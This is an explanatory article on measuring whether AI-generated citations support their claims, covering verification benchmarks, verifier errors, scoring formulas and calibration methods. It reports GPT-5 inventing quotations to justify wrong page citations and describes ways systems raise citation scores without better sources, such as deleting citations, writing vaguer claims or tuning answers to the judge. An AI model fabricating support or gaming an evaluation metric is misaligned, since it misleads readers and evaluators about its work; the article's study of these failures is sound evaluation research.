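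LLM-AggreFact is larger, with 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets of summaries, AI-written answers and Wikipedia sentences. The researchers who made MiniCheck also created this benchmark. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes LLM-AggreFact's task as checking whether a statement logically follows from a given text. The overall score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets.

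In 2025, *HalluGuard* reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model. By 15 November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from the specialized model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a three-model product that their company sells.

That puts GauntletScore 0.06 points ahead of nimble-v4-max, a smaller difference than one claim can make. AggreFact-CNN, one of the eleven datasets, has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises the overall average by 0.08 points. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead by about 0.8 points. Hobbs and Hinson call the two systems statistically indistinguishable.

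Verifiers with similar balanced accuracy can also differ in how often they make each type of error. GauntletScore accepts 82% of supported claims and catches 77% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, accepts 89% but catches only 67%. Their balanced accuracies differ by less than two points, but an editor looking for bad citations would notice the ten-point difference in catch rate.

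### VeriCite: detecting an error and naming it

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on VeriCite's 1,453 citations. For each citation, the model received the evidence passage and had to choose either "Correct" or one of the nine error categories described earlier.

Most of the errors are artificial. For part of the dataset, annotators wrote correct citation sentences based on questions and answers about research papers, then distorted the sentences. The rest came from an earlier collection that already contained distorted citations, which the annotators sorted into categories.

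The largest open Qwen model had the best ten-way macro-F1, at 60.1. GPT-6.1-sol scored 59.1, and the two models' margins of error overlap. The table gives the range of F1 scores for the eight models when they reasoned before answering.

| Label | Citations | F1, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | 431 | 92–99 |
| Correct | 504 | 78–86 |
| Numeric Error | 85 | 73–87 |
| Opposite | 92 | 62–75 |
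| Tortured Phrase | 47 | 26–82 |
| Entity Error | 116 | 39–55 |
| Over-Generalization | 74 | 28–53 |
| Over-Specific | 61 | 17–52 |
| Partial Evidence | 25 | 19–43 |
| Other | 18 | 0–6 |

The "Other" class lowers the macro-F1 average. It covers only 18 citations but counts for a tenth of the average, and almost every model scored zero on it. Leaving it out would raise the top score to about 67.

Some low scores reflect a different standard from the human labelers' more than misreading by the verifier. Qwen-3.6-Plus identified "device learning" in a citation as a minor typo for "machine learning" and accepted the citation. For the dataset with 278 extra annotations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference correctly and accepted "300" as a reasonable approximation.

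Reasoning before answering raised ten-way macro-F1 by 13 points on average across the seven models that could run with and without it. The gains were largest for the two scope errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, rose from 3 to 39 on Over-Generalization. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly lower with reasoning.

#### How well the models detected errors

Liu and colleagues merged the nine error categories into one "incorrect" label to measure error detection alone. They report macro-F1 scores of 90 to 97 for this two-way decision and an average gain of only 1.4 points from reasoning.

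These figures conflict with the table above. Merging the error categories doesn't change which citations a model labels correct, so F1 for "Correct" should stay at 78 to 86. Even if F1 for the merged "incorrect" label were 100, the average of the two could not exceed 93. But the reported scores with reasoning run from 91.8 to 96.7, and each of the eight models scores above the maximum possible given its own F1 for "Correct".

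If the category scores are right, two-way macro-F1 was between about 80 and 90. The models would still be much better at detecting errors than at classifying them, but they would make several times as many mistakes as the published figure implies. For GPT-6.1-sol, an F1 of 82 on "Correct" implies between about 150 and 220 wrong verdicts among the 1,453 citations, compared with about 63 implied by its reported two-way result.

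The mix of errors also makes detection easier. "No Evidence" accounts for 431 of the 949 incorrect citations, or 45%, and the models almost always recognized it. The same models would probably score lower if Partial Evidence or scope errors made up a larger share. Real citation checking also requires finding the relevant passage, which the benchmark doesn't test because annotators had already found it.

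### Wrong cases and wrong pages

Verma made bad legal citations without rewriting any sentences. A program took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed only the reference, at three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** a case from an unrelated document replaces the cited case.
- **Medium:** another case cited earlier in the same document replaces it. This was possible only for court opinions, because the collection of briefs lacks the preceding paragraphs.
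- **Hard:** the case stays the same, but the page number changes.

The study tested fourteen configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy replacements and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. They caught only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The results for briefs are less precise because the briefs contained at most 145 citations with page numbers.

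In one hard example, an opinion quotes a case for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364, but the program changed the reference to page 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that does not appear on that page.

For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 invented support, writing that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it doesn't. Among the misses where the citing passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page in 92% of cases, which an ordinary text search could have caught.

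In a smaller test, Verma replaced the cited case with one that the original case discusses only to distinguish or criticize. With the standard prompt, models caught 68% to 100% of these replacements, though each set contained fewer than 40. The results point to these replacements being easier to detect than wrong pages, contrary to Verma's suggestion that they may be even harder.

#### False alarms

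Models that caught more wrong pages often rejected more good citations. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but flagged 35% of the original citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and flagged 4%. Verma counts every original citation as correct, so some of these false alarms may be real mistakes by judges or lawyers.

A stricter prompt included instructions to confirm that quoted words appear on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matches. The table shows results for five configurations, with the standard prompt before each arrow and the stricter prompt after it.

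| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught (%) | Opinions: good citations flagged (%) | Briefs: wrong pages caught (%) | Briefs: good citations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 → 78 | 35 → 49 | 80 → 89 | 51 → 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 → 66 | 16 → 23 | 64 → 91 | 15 → 24 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60 → 73 | 13 → 20 | 82 → 89 | 14 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 → 52 | 4 → 5 | 54 → 77 | 5 → 7 |
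| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 68 | 11 → 14 | 83 → 89 | 12 → 19 |

Reasoning raised the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught by 11 percentage points in opinions and 18 in briefs, while false alarms fell slightly.

Verma's conclusion that the stricter prompt made models more skeptical but not more selective seems too harsh. In 13 of the 14 configurations for court opinions, the stricter prompt raised the share of wrong pages caught by more than it raised the share of good citations flagged. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of wrong pages caught rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of good citations flagged rose by 1 point.

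In practice, good citations far outnumber bad ones. Suppose an opinion has 100 citations with page numbers, five of them wrong. At the rates for GPT-5.4 with reasoning, the standard prompt would catch three of the five and flag 12 good citations. The stricter prompt would catch about four and flag 18 or 19. With the stricter prompt, a reviewer would have to read several more good citations for each additional error found.

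#### Does a wrong page always remove support?

A legal opinion may repeat its main point on several pages, so a citation can remain accurate after the page number changes. If a model accepts such a citation, the benchmark wrongly counts a miss. This may explain a few of GPT-5's apparent misses, because in 8% of those with a quotation, the quoted words appeared on the new page.

The three legal analysts' verdicts do not settle the question. Of the ten citations from court opinions that all three judged, seven had a changed page. The analysts agreed unanimously on six of those seven, but they judged the whole opinion, not the new page. For briefs, Verma classifies seven of the ten shared citations as medium replacements, a kind the study could not create for briefs, so it is unclear how many wrong pages in briefs anyone checked.

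Correcting label errors of this kind would probably not close the gap. The analysts' verdicts on citations from court opinions matched the intended labels 88% of the time. If the other 12% reflects altered citations that remained supported, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning accepted every one, its detection rate for wrong pages would rise from 60% to 68%. It would still miss about a third of the real errors.

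### Why the two studies can both be right

Liu and colleagues report high detection scores while Verma reports many misses, partly because the two studies used different kinds of bad citations. Their results are close where the errors are similar. Models caught nearly all of Verma's wrong cases and were nearly as good at recognizing VeriCite's "No Evidence" citations, many of which probably point to unrelated sources.

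VeriCite's and Verma's harder errors have less in common. A typical VeriCite distortion makes the sentence conflict with the passage. If the passage says 30% and the sentence says 50%, the model's input contains both figures. Verma's wrong pages usually don't contradict the claim. They come from the same case and often discuss the same dispute, so the model has to detect that a particular statement is missing.

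The good citations differ too. Annotators wrote many of VeriCite's correct sentences directly from the evidence passages, so the wording tends to match. Verma's good citations come from working legal documents, where a paragraph may contain several citations and the support may be indirect, so they are harder to recognize. This helps explain the false alarms.

The models may also explain some of the difference, since none appears in both studies and VeriCite's include newer ones. Running the same models on both benchmarks would show how much of the difference they explain. Both studies gave the models the text to judge, so neither tested whether a model can find the right passage in a long document. According to Verma, AI agents built to check citations did worst on wrong page references and misdescribed content in another legal benchmark from 2026.

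### A good verifier on one dataset may fail on another

Ding and colleagues tested whether a verifier that does well on one dataset can be trusted on another. They ran eight automatic scorers on 1,610 pairs from four AttributionBench datasets and on a separate collection, HAGRID. The table shows four of the scorers. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, using numerical representations from a language model.

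| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The numbers are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

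The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore did best. Letting the entailment model read twice as much text did not help. Long answers alone cannot explain its poor result on LFQA, since it also did best on HAGRID. Long evidence remains a possible cause, because LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, while HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations.

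Word overlap's success on LFQA may again reflect where the bad citations came from. A score of 0.80 means unsupported sentences there usually share fewer words with their evidence than supported ones do. If many of the unsupported sentences are off topic, BERTScore can reject them without detecting subtler errors.

Choosing the scorer with the best average on past datasets did not reliably find the best one for a new dataset. Ding and colleagues checked this on four datasets, each time picking the scorer with the best average on three and testing it on the fourth. The chosen scorer averaged 0.172 below the best scorer for the fourth dataset. Using MiniCheck every time reduced that gap to 0.044, but the researchers could know this only after seeing all four results. They recommend labeling a sample of the target material and comparing verifiers on it.

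Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, performed more consistently than the automatic scorers, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four AttributionBench datasets. It cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

Agreement between two strong models is also a poor substitute for human labels. On the 160 pairs that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 both labeled, Cohen's kappa was 0.83 between the models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. The models may share the same mistakes, or some of the human labels may be wrong.

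### When the labels are wrong

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They had already removed claims that were unclear on their own or nearly copied from the source. Four language models then judged the examples, and at least one disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. Other models reviewed the reasoning behind those disagreements and discarded the weak cases, leaving 344 examples for people to examine.

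Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 344 examples. They found that 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the full set. The model was wrong in the other 68. Seo and colleagues caution that these rates do not apply to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the nine verifiers. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, because larger models gained more. OpenAI's o1, for example, rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved from third to second. MiniCheck remained weak on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

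However, the method favors large language models. Researchers reviewed a label only if one of the four models disagreed with it, so every correction moved a label toward some large model's verdict. Seo and colleagues excluded those four models from the ranking, but other large models may make similar judgments. If MiniCheck alone disagreed with a wrong label, that label stayed. The reviewers also read the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them, as seeing GPT-4o's label may have swayed the judges in the TREC study.

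The same selection explains why o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. These examples were in the set because a strong model had disagreed with the original label. Another strong model would probably disagree with it too and be scored as wrong, so o1's low score is weak evidence of poor judgment.

Seo and colleagues also found that nearly all the models improved when shown nine worked examples, with o1 rising to 88.7 on the corrected set. They suspect that examples convey borderline cases that are hard to describe in an instruction.

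Label errors are a particular concern in small datasets. Seo and colleagues reviewed a sample of 47 claims labeled unsupported in AggreFact-CNN, and only 21 remained in that group afterward. GauntletScore's lead on LLM-AggreFact comes from this dataset. Hobbs and Hinson used the original labels, under which GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and one of its component models caught 21. If a similar share of those 57 labels is wrong or debatable, the sources may actually support some of the extra claims GauntletScore caught.

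## Turning verdicts into a citation score

To score an answer, a researcher has to combine the verdicts on its claim-citation pairs into one or two numbers. Most studies report citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements supported by their cited sources taken together, and precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. When recall is low, readers find statements they cannot verify from the citations, and when precision is low, they open sources that do not help.

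### Recall and precision in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned these two ideas into formulas a program can compute. In their benchmark, ALCE, a system answers questions from three datasets. It finds 100-word passages in a large collection and cites up to three of them for each statement. The TRUE entailment model judges, yes or no, whether the cited passages support the statement.

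For a statement *s* with a set of citations *C*, the rules are:

- **Recall** is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and the passages in *C*, joined together, entail *s*. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Precision** for a single citation *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is **irrelevant** if it does not entail *s* on its own and the other citations in *C* still entail *s* without it.

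ALCE averages recall over the statements in an answer and precision over its citations. A redundant citation does not lower precision if it supports the whole statement by itself. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because human writers often cite extra sources to add credibility, and readers may want several sources for content such as medical advice.

The rule works less well for sources that each support only part of a statement. An example is the earlier statement that George Harrison released his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968 and died in November 2001. The discography supports the first half and the obituary supports the second. The table shows how the scores change as the writer adds or removes sources, assuming that every verdict is correct. The third column of scores uses the definition from Liu, Zhang and Liang's study of search engines, under which a partly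 supporting citation counts if the citations together support the whole statement and none of them does so alone. The last column averages separate verdicts on each source, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Sources cited | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | Precision, Liu, Zhang and Liang | Average of separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discography, obituary | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0.50 |
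| Discography, obituary, moth paper | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| Discography, two obituaries | 1 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0.50 |
| Discography, obituary, full biography | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Discography only | 0 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0.50 |

ALCE handles the moth paper correctly. But when the writer adds a second obituary, ALCE counts both obituaries as irrelevant, because the statement would still be supported if either one were removed, though not if both were. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula wrongly penalizes partial support in such cases, and say that no model available to them could detect partial support reliably.

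This flaw shows up in ALCE's comparison with human judges, who gave credit for partial support. Cohen's kappa between ALCE and the judges was 0.70 for recall but only 0.53 for precision. The judges accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked irrelevant.

The choice of formula can also change which system scores higher. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same outputs with ALCE's formulas and with a revised definition. With ALCE's formulas, gpt-3.5-turbo had a precision of 39.5, compared with 61.6 for the much smaller llama2-7b. With the revised definition, gpt-3.5-turbo was slightly higher, at 72.3 compared with 70.3. Recall changed by less than three points for either model.

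### TREC's weighted scores

The TREC evaluations give partial support half a point. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences.

Thakur and colleagues illustrate this with an answer of three sentences. The passage cited for the first sentence partially supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third sentence has no citation:

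weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50

A sentence without a citation therefore lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) kept both formulas for the 2025 evaluation, as reported in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*.

In both years, judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence. Each sentence then has at most one verdict, so recall equals precision multiplied by the share of sentences with a citation. In the example, recall is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50. If every sentence has a citation, precision and recall are identical.

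Precision and recall can rank systems differently when some leave many sentences uncited. In the 2024 results, human judges gave one system a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, which implies that it left roughly a third of its sentences uncited. Another system cited every sentence and scored 0.534 on both, so it ranked below the first on precision but above it on recall. When GPT-4o replaced the human judges, the first system's precision rose to 0.791 and its recall to 0.514.

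Reading only the first citation saves money, but it lets a system follow one good source with several useless ones without lowering its score. The 2026 rules allow up to three citations per sentence, with the strongest first. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), who entered that year, describe extending the formulas to several citations while developing their system. Their precision averages the points over all citations. Their recall averages the points within each sentence, then over all sentences, counting sentences without a citation as 0.

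This version penalizes padding but gives no credit when sources fully support a sentence only in combination. The discography and the obituary together support every word of the sentence in the Harrison table, but they score 0.50 (last column), the same as the discography alone. Under ALCE, recall is 1 for the pair and 0 for the discography alone. Two studies can therefore both report "citation recall" but differ on whether adding the second source raises the score.

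### Which statements count

Recall also depends on which statements are counted as needing a citation. Gao and colleagues count all of them because they observed that almost every sentence in their systems' answers needs a source. But in CiteEval, Xu and colleagues' annotators traced 13% of statements to something other than the retrieved passages, mostly to earlier sentences in the same answer. If a system left all of those statements uncited, its ALCE recall could not exceed 87%, even with perfect citations elsewhere.

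Xu and colleagues offer two ways to score the remaining statements. "Full" scoring includes every statement that needs a citation and penalizes those without one. "Cited" scoring skips uncited statements, on the grounds that users of commercial search tools see only the cited sources. "Cited" scoring therefore evaluates the citations a reader sees, but not whether any are missing.

ALCE-style scores correlated only weakly with annotators' ratings of whole answers, at 0.22 for recall and 0.17 for precision, where 1 is a perfect match. This is partly because the annotators rated redundancy and credibility as well as support. A different recall measure that used GPT-4o reached 0.53, so the older entailment model or the details of the formula probably also contributed to the low correlations.

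Studies often combine recall and precision into F1, which can hide a difference that matters to users. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares two ways of adding citations to the same answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's own citations had a recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1, for an F1 of 59.7. Those from a smaller model trained to add citations had a recall of 54.8 and a precision of 65.9, for an F1 of 59.8. A reader who wants to verify every statement would prefer Llama's citations, while one who dislikes opening useless links would prefer the smaller model's.

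The score also depends on whether we average over answers or over citations. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which is good, and another has nine, of which three are good. Averaging the two answers' scores gives a precision of 67%, which describes a typical answer, while pooling the ten citations gives 40%, which describes a typical citation.

### Raising a score without finding better sources

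#### Citing less

The easiest way to raise precision is to delete doubtful citations. Suppose an answer has ten sentences with one citation each, and six of the citations fully support their sentences. Precision and recall are both 60%. If the system deletes the other four citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%, although the sentences themselves have not changed. Under "Cited" scoring, recall would also rise to 100%.

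Irankhah and colleagues did this on a larger scale, using a language model to check their system's citations and remove those it classified as unsupported. On practice questions, they measured a rise in precision from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24.3% of the sentences or similar units had no citation.

Removing a bad citation spares readers false assurance, but the statement may still be wrong, and they now have no source to check. Irankhah and colleagues suggest revising the sentence at the same time. A system could also delete the sentence, which would raise recall but make the answer shorter and perhaps less useful.

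#### Copying the source

A sentence copied from a passage will almost certainly pass a check against that passage. Gao and colleagues tested two such shortcuts on one of their datasets, using the top-ranked search passage.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 73.6 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 40.4 |
| Whole top passage, citing itself | 99.4 | 99.4 | 20.8 | 35.1 |
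| First two sentences of that passage | 98.7 | 98.7 | 67.2 | 18.9 |

Fluency here measures how closely the text resembles human answers, and correctness is the share of expected short answers that the text contains. Gao and colleagues conclude that their three measures together detect both shortcuts. They do, but they barely detect the first, copying the whole passage. That shortcut lowered correctness by five points, and its low fluency score came mainly from the text's unnatural length. A program that copied a few well-chosen sentences from several passages might score well on all three measures.

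#### Writing vaguer claims

A vague sentence is easier to support than a specific one. Upadhyay and colleagues give an example of three sentences from an answer about the social impact of sports, all judged against the same passage. The first calls the impact "multi-faceted" and lists athlete pay, inclusion, culture and business. It received full support, though it adds almost nothing, because the user had asked about those same topics. A more informative sentence about Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers received only partial support because it added that racial inequality remains a concern, and a sentence about the effects of COVID-19 received no support.

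A system could improve its score by replacing the second and third sentences with more sentences like the first. Sometimes removing detail is the right correction, as when a writer drops a figure that the source does not contain. The citation score rises equally in both cases, so a researcher needs a separate measure of how much useful information the answer provides.

#### Optimizing for the verifier

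A system that uses a verifier to choose its answers will tend to score higher with that verifier than with human judges. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the samples that people also judged, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points on one dataset and 10.2 on another, while the human judgments showed smaller gains of 4.6 and 8.9 points.

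The gap between automatic and human scores can be much larger. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports automatic support scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for answers tuned to the judge, while weighted precision from human judges in a different TREC task ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

### Different verifiers on the same answers

A citation score depends on the verifier, even when nobody tries to inflate it. Goo and colleagues measured this using answers to questions that draw on several research papers. Four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters each wrote answers within two published research pipelines, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and in a simpler non-agentic baseline. The researchers kept the retrieved passages fixed, so the results reflect how the models wrote and cited rather than how well they searched.

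Five verifiers judged the citations. Goo and colleagues had first tested all five on 208 human-labeled pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. The table shows how often each verifier flagged a citation as unsupported.

| Verifier | Unsupported claims correctly flagged | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 92% | 50% |
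| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 97% | 75% |

The measured share of unsupported citations in the AI-written answers was about 3% with AttrScore and 14% to 18% with DeBERTa. Goo and colleagues present this as a range for identical outputs, but the 3% comes from the baseline without an agentic pipeline. The two pipelines' unsupported shares were a few points higher than the baseline's with each verifier, so the full range reflects a change of system as well as verifier.

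A smaller test avoids this problem by having three of the verifiers judge the same 300 citations. AttrScore flagged 4.3% of them, GPT-4o 6.7% and DeBERTa 17.7%, so the highest rate is still about four times the lowest.

The three verifiers also disagreed about which citations to flag. Goo and colleagues measure this with negative-specific agreement, which is twice the number of citations that both verifiers in a pair flagged, divided by the sum of their flags. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.30, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the equivalent measure on supported citations. The counts can be recovered from the published percentages. The last column shows the highest possible agreement, which would occur if every flag from the verifier with fewer flags matched one from the other.

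| Verifiers | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Negative-specific agreement | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The scores are similar, but the models disagree in two different ways. DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, plus 44 others, so those two differ mostly in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations but only five of the same ones, so their criteria for an error differ. These counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for AttrScore and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

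Goo and colleagues conclude that no single verifier's flags are trustworthy and that studies cannot compare rates without naming the verifier and the procedure. The second conclusion follows from the results. The results don't establish the first, because the 300 citations had no human labels and one of the three verifiers may have been mostly right.

### Correcting for the verifier's errors

If researchers know how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true share of unsupported citations from the share it flags. Let

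- *q* be the share of all citations that the verifier flags,
- *π* the true share of unsupported citations,
- *d* the share of unsupported citations that it catches, and
- *f* the share of supported citations that it wrongly flags.

The flags consist of correct catches and false alarms:

*q* = *πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For example, suppose a verifier catches 80% of unsupported citations, wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, and flags 10% of all citations. The estimated share of unsupported citations is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. When bad citations are rare, this estimate depends heavily on *f*, the share of supported citations wrongly flagged. If *f* were 8% instead of 5%, the estimate would drop to about 2.8%.

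Goo and colleagues do not make this correction, but their figures allow it. With the SciFact error rates and the shares flagged among the 300 citations, the estimates are:

AttrScore: *π* = (0.043 − 0.10) / (0.54 − 0.10) = −0.13

DeBERTa: *π* = (0.177 − 0.75) / (0.97 − 0.75) = −2.6

A share of citations cannot be negative, so these error rates cannot hold for the AI-written answers. If DeBERTa had flagged 75% of the supported claims and 97% of the unsupported ones in those answers, it would have flagged at least 75% of all claims, whatever the mix, but it flagged less than 18%.

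The result for AttrScore is less clear. On a separate set of 802 SciFact pairs, it wrongly flagged only 6% of supported claims. With the error rates from that set, the estimate is just below zero. Chance variation among the 300 citations could explain this, but it could not plausibly explain the result for DeBERTa.

This is probably because the two kinds of material differ. An AI system has the passage in its input when it writes a sentence and often stays close to the wording, which makes correct support easier to recognize. SciFact's claims may require more inference from the evidence. Whatever the cause, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate on the AI-written answers was probably at most about 18%. As long as a verifier flags unsupported citations more often than supported ones, *f* cannot be higher than *q*.

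This also weakens Goo and colleagues' argument, based on the SciFact error rates, that false alarms explain most of the increase from lenient to strict verifiers. They may still be right, but DeBERTa's extra flags could also include real errors that AttrScore missed. To find out, someone would have to label a sample of the AI-written citations, including some that no verifier flagged, and use it to measure *d* and *f*.

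### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

Some users care less about the overall rate than about how many bad citations get past the check. For them, Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction, which chooses a verifier's threshold from human-labeled examples:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labeled unsupported, and have the verifier give each a support score from 0 to 1.
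2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose *α*, the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss.
4. Calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Use the *k*th score as the threshold, and flag every new citation with that score or a lower one.

With 25 labeled citations and *α* = 0.10, (25 + 1) × 0.90 is 23.4, so *k* is 24. The threshold is the 24th lowest of the 25 scores.

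The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. Suppose a new unsupported citation is drawn the same way as the 25 labeled ones, so that all 26 are interchangeable. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 26 positions in the combined ranking. The verifier catches it if its score falls in one of the first 24 positions, which has a probability of 24/26, or 92.3%. Tied scores can only raise this figure. The guarantee holds however accurate the verifier is and however its scores are distributed.

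In 1,000 random trials with 25 labeled citations, this threshold caught 92.2% of unsupported citations on average. The 90th percentile of the same scores, a more obvious choice, caught only 84.8%. With about 200 labeled citations, the two methods gave nearly the same result. For *α* = 0.10, the conformal method needs at least nine unsupported examples, because with fewer, *k* would be larger than *n*.

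The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labeled citations, so a threshold chosen from one particular set can do worse. It also covers only the share of bad citations caught, not the number of good ones flagged, so a poor verifier can meet the target by flagging almost everything.

#### Why the catch rate fell from 90% to 37%

Goo and colleagues set their threshold using questions about research papers. For unsupported examples, they paired answers with other passages from the same paper. Most of these pairs were easy for AttrScore to reject, and a threshold of 0.42 rejected 90% of them.

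With the same threshold, AttrScore caught only 37% of 71 SciFact claims that the evidence contradicted, and scored the rest above the threshold. A stricter threshold that caught 98% of the easy examples caught just 61% of these claims. The rank argument no longer applied because the new citations did not resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Catching 90% of the harder errors required a threshold of 0.83, which is also the average score of *supported* claims in SciFact. At that threshold, the verifier would flag about 46% of the AI-written citations for someone to read, compared with about 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2 at the original threshold. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact claims as close to the hardest case, so the catch rate for real errors probably lies between 37% and 90%.

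They recommend setting a new threshold for each system by labeling at least 200 of its flagged citations. This advice is seriously flawed if the flags come from the old threshold, because every labeled citation would then score at or below it. The new threshold could never be higher, and the sample would exclude the errors that the verifier missed. The labels have to come from a random sample of all citations, flagged or not.

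The method needs more labels when the sample is random, because *n* in the formula is the number of unsupported citations only. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, 200 labels would provide about ten unsupported citations, and collecting 200 of them would take about 4,000 labels.

### What a reported score should state

A figure such as "82% citation precision" is comparable with another study's only if the reader can tell how the researchers produced it. The report should state:

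- whether the unit is a sentence or a smaller claim, and which citations apply to it;
- how much of each source the verifier read, since cutting passages short can create false failures;
- how the score treats partial support, and whether the verifier judged the sources together or one at a time;
- the formulas for recall and precision, the treatment of uncited statements, and whether the average is over citations or answers;
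- the verifier's version, instructions and threshold, and whether the system's developers used the same verifier to improve its answers;
- the verifier's error rates on human-labeled citations from the same system, with the number of labels.

The last item takes the most work and does the most to make results from different verifiers comparable. Suppose a study's verifier flags 19% of 1,200 citations as unsupported. On a random sample with human labels, it catches 80% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The corrected share of unsupported citations is (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 13%. Another study with a stricter verifier might flag 30% and get a similar corrected share, provided that both studies use the same definition of support.

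## Why a check that sources exist overstates faithfulness

The share of citations that pass an existence check is only an upper limit on the share that are supported, because a source must exist to support a claim but can exist without supporting it. When AI systems search before they write, the supported share can fall more than 50 percentage points below that limit. An existence check is a tempting substitute because it needs only the reference and somewhere to look it up, while measuring support takes a verifier, the text of every source and a sample of human labels.

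### How an existence check works

The simplest check opens a link and passes the citation if a page loads. If the reference includes a DOI, the checker can look up the DOI record and compare the title and authors. For a court decision, the checker can use the volume and page number to find the case and compare its name. When a reference has no identifier, the checker has to search for the title and decide whether the closest result is the same work.

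Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, automated this kind of title search for computer science papers. Their program works in four steps:

1. It extracts the title, authors, year and place of publication from each reference in a PDF.
2. It searches for the title in its record of earlier checks, then in the computer science bibliography DBLP, Google Scholar and the open web, stopping when it finds a match.
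3. If every search fails, a language model reads the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the program repeats the search.
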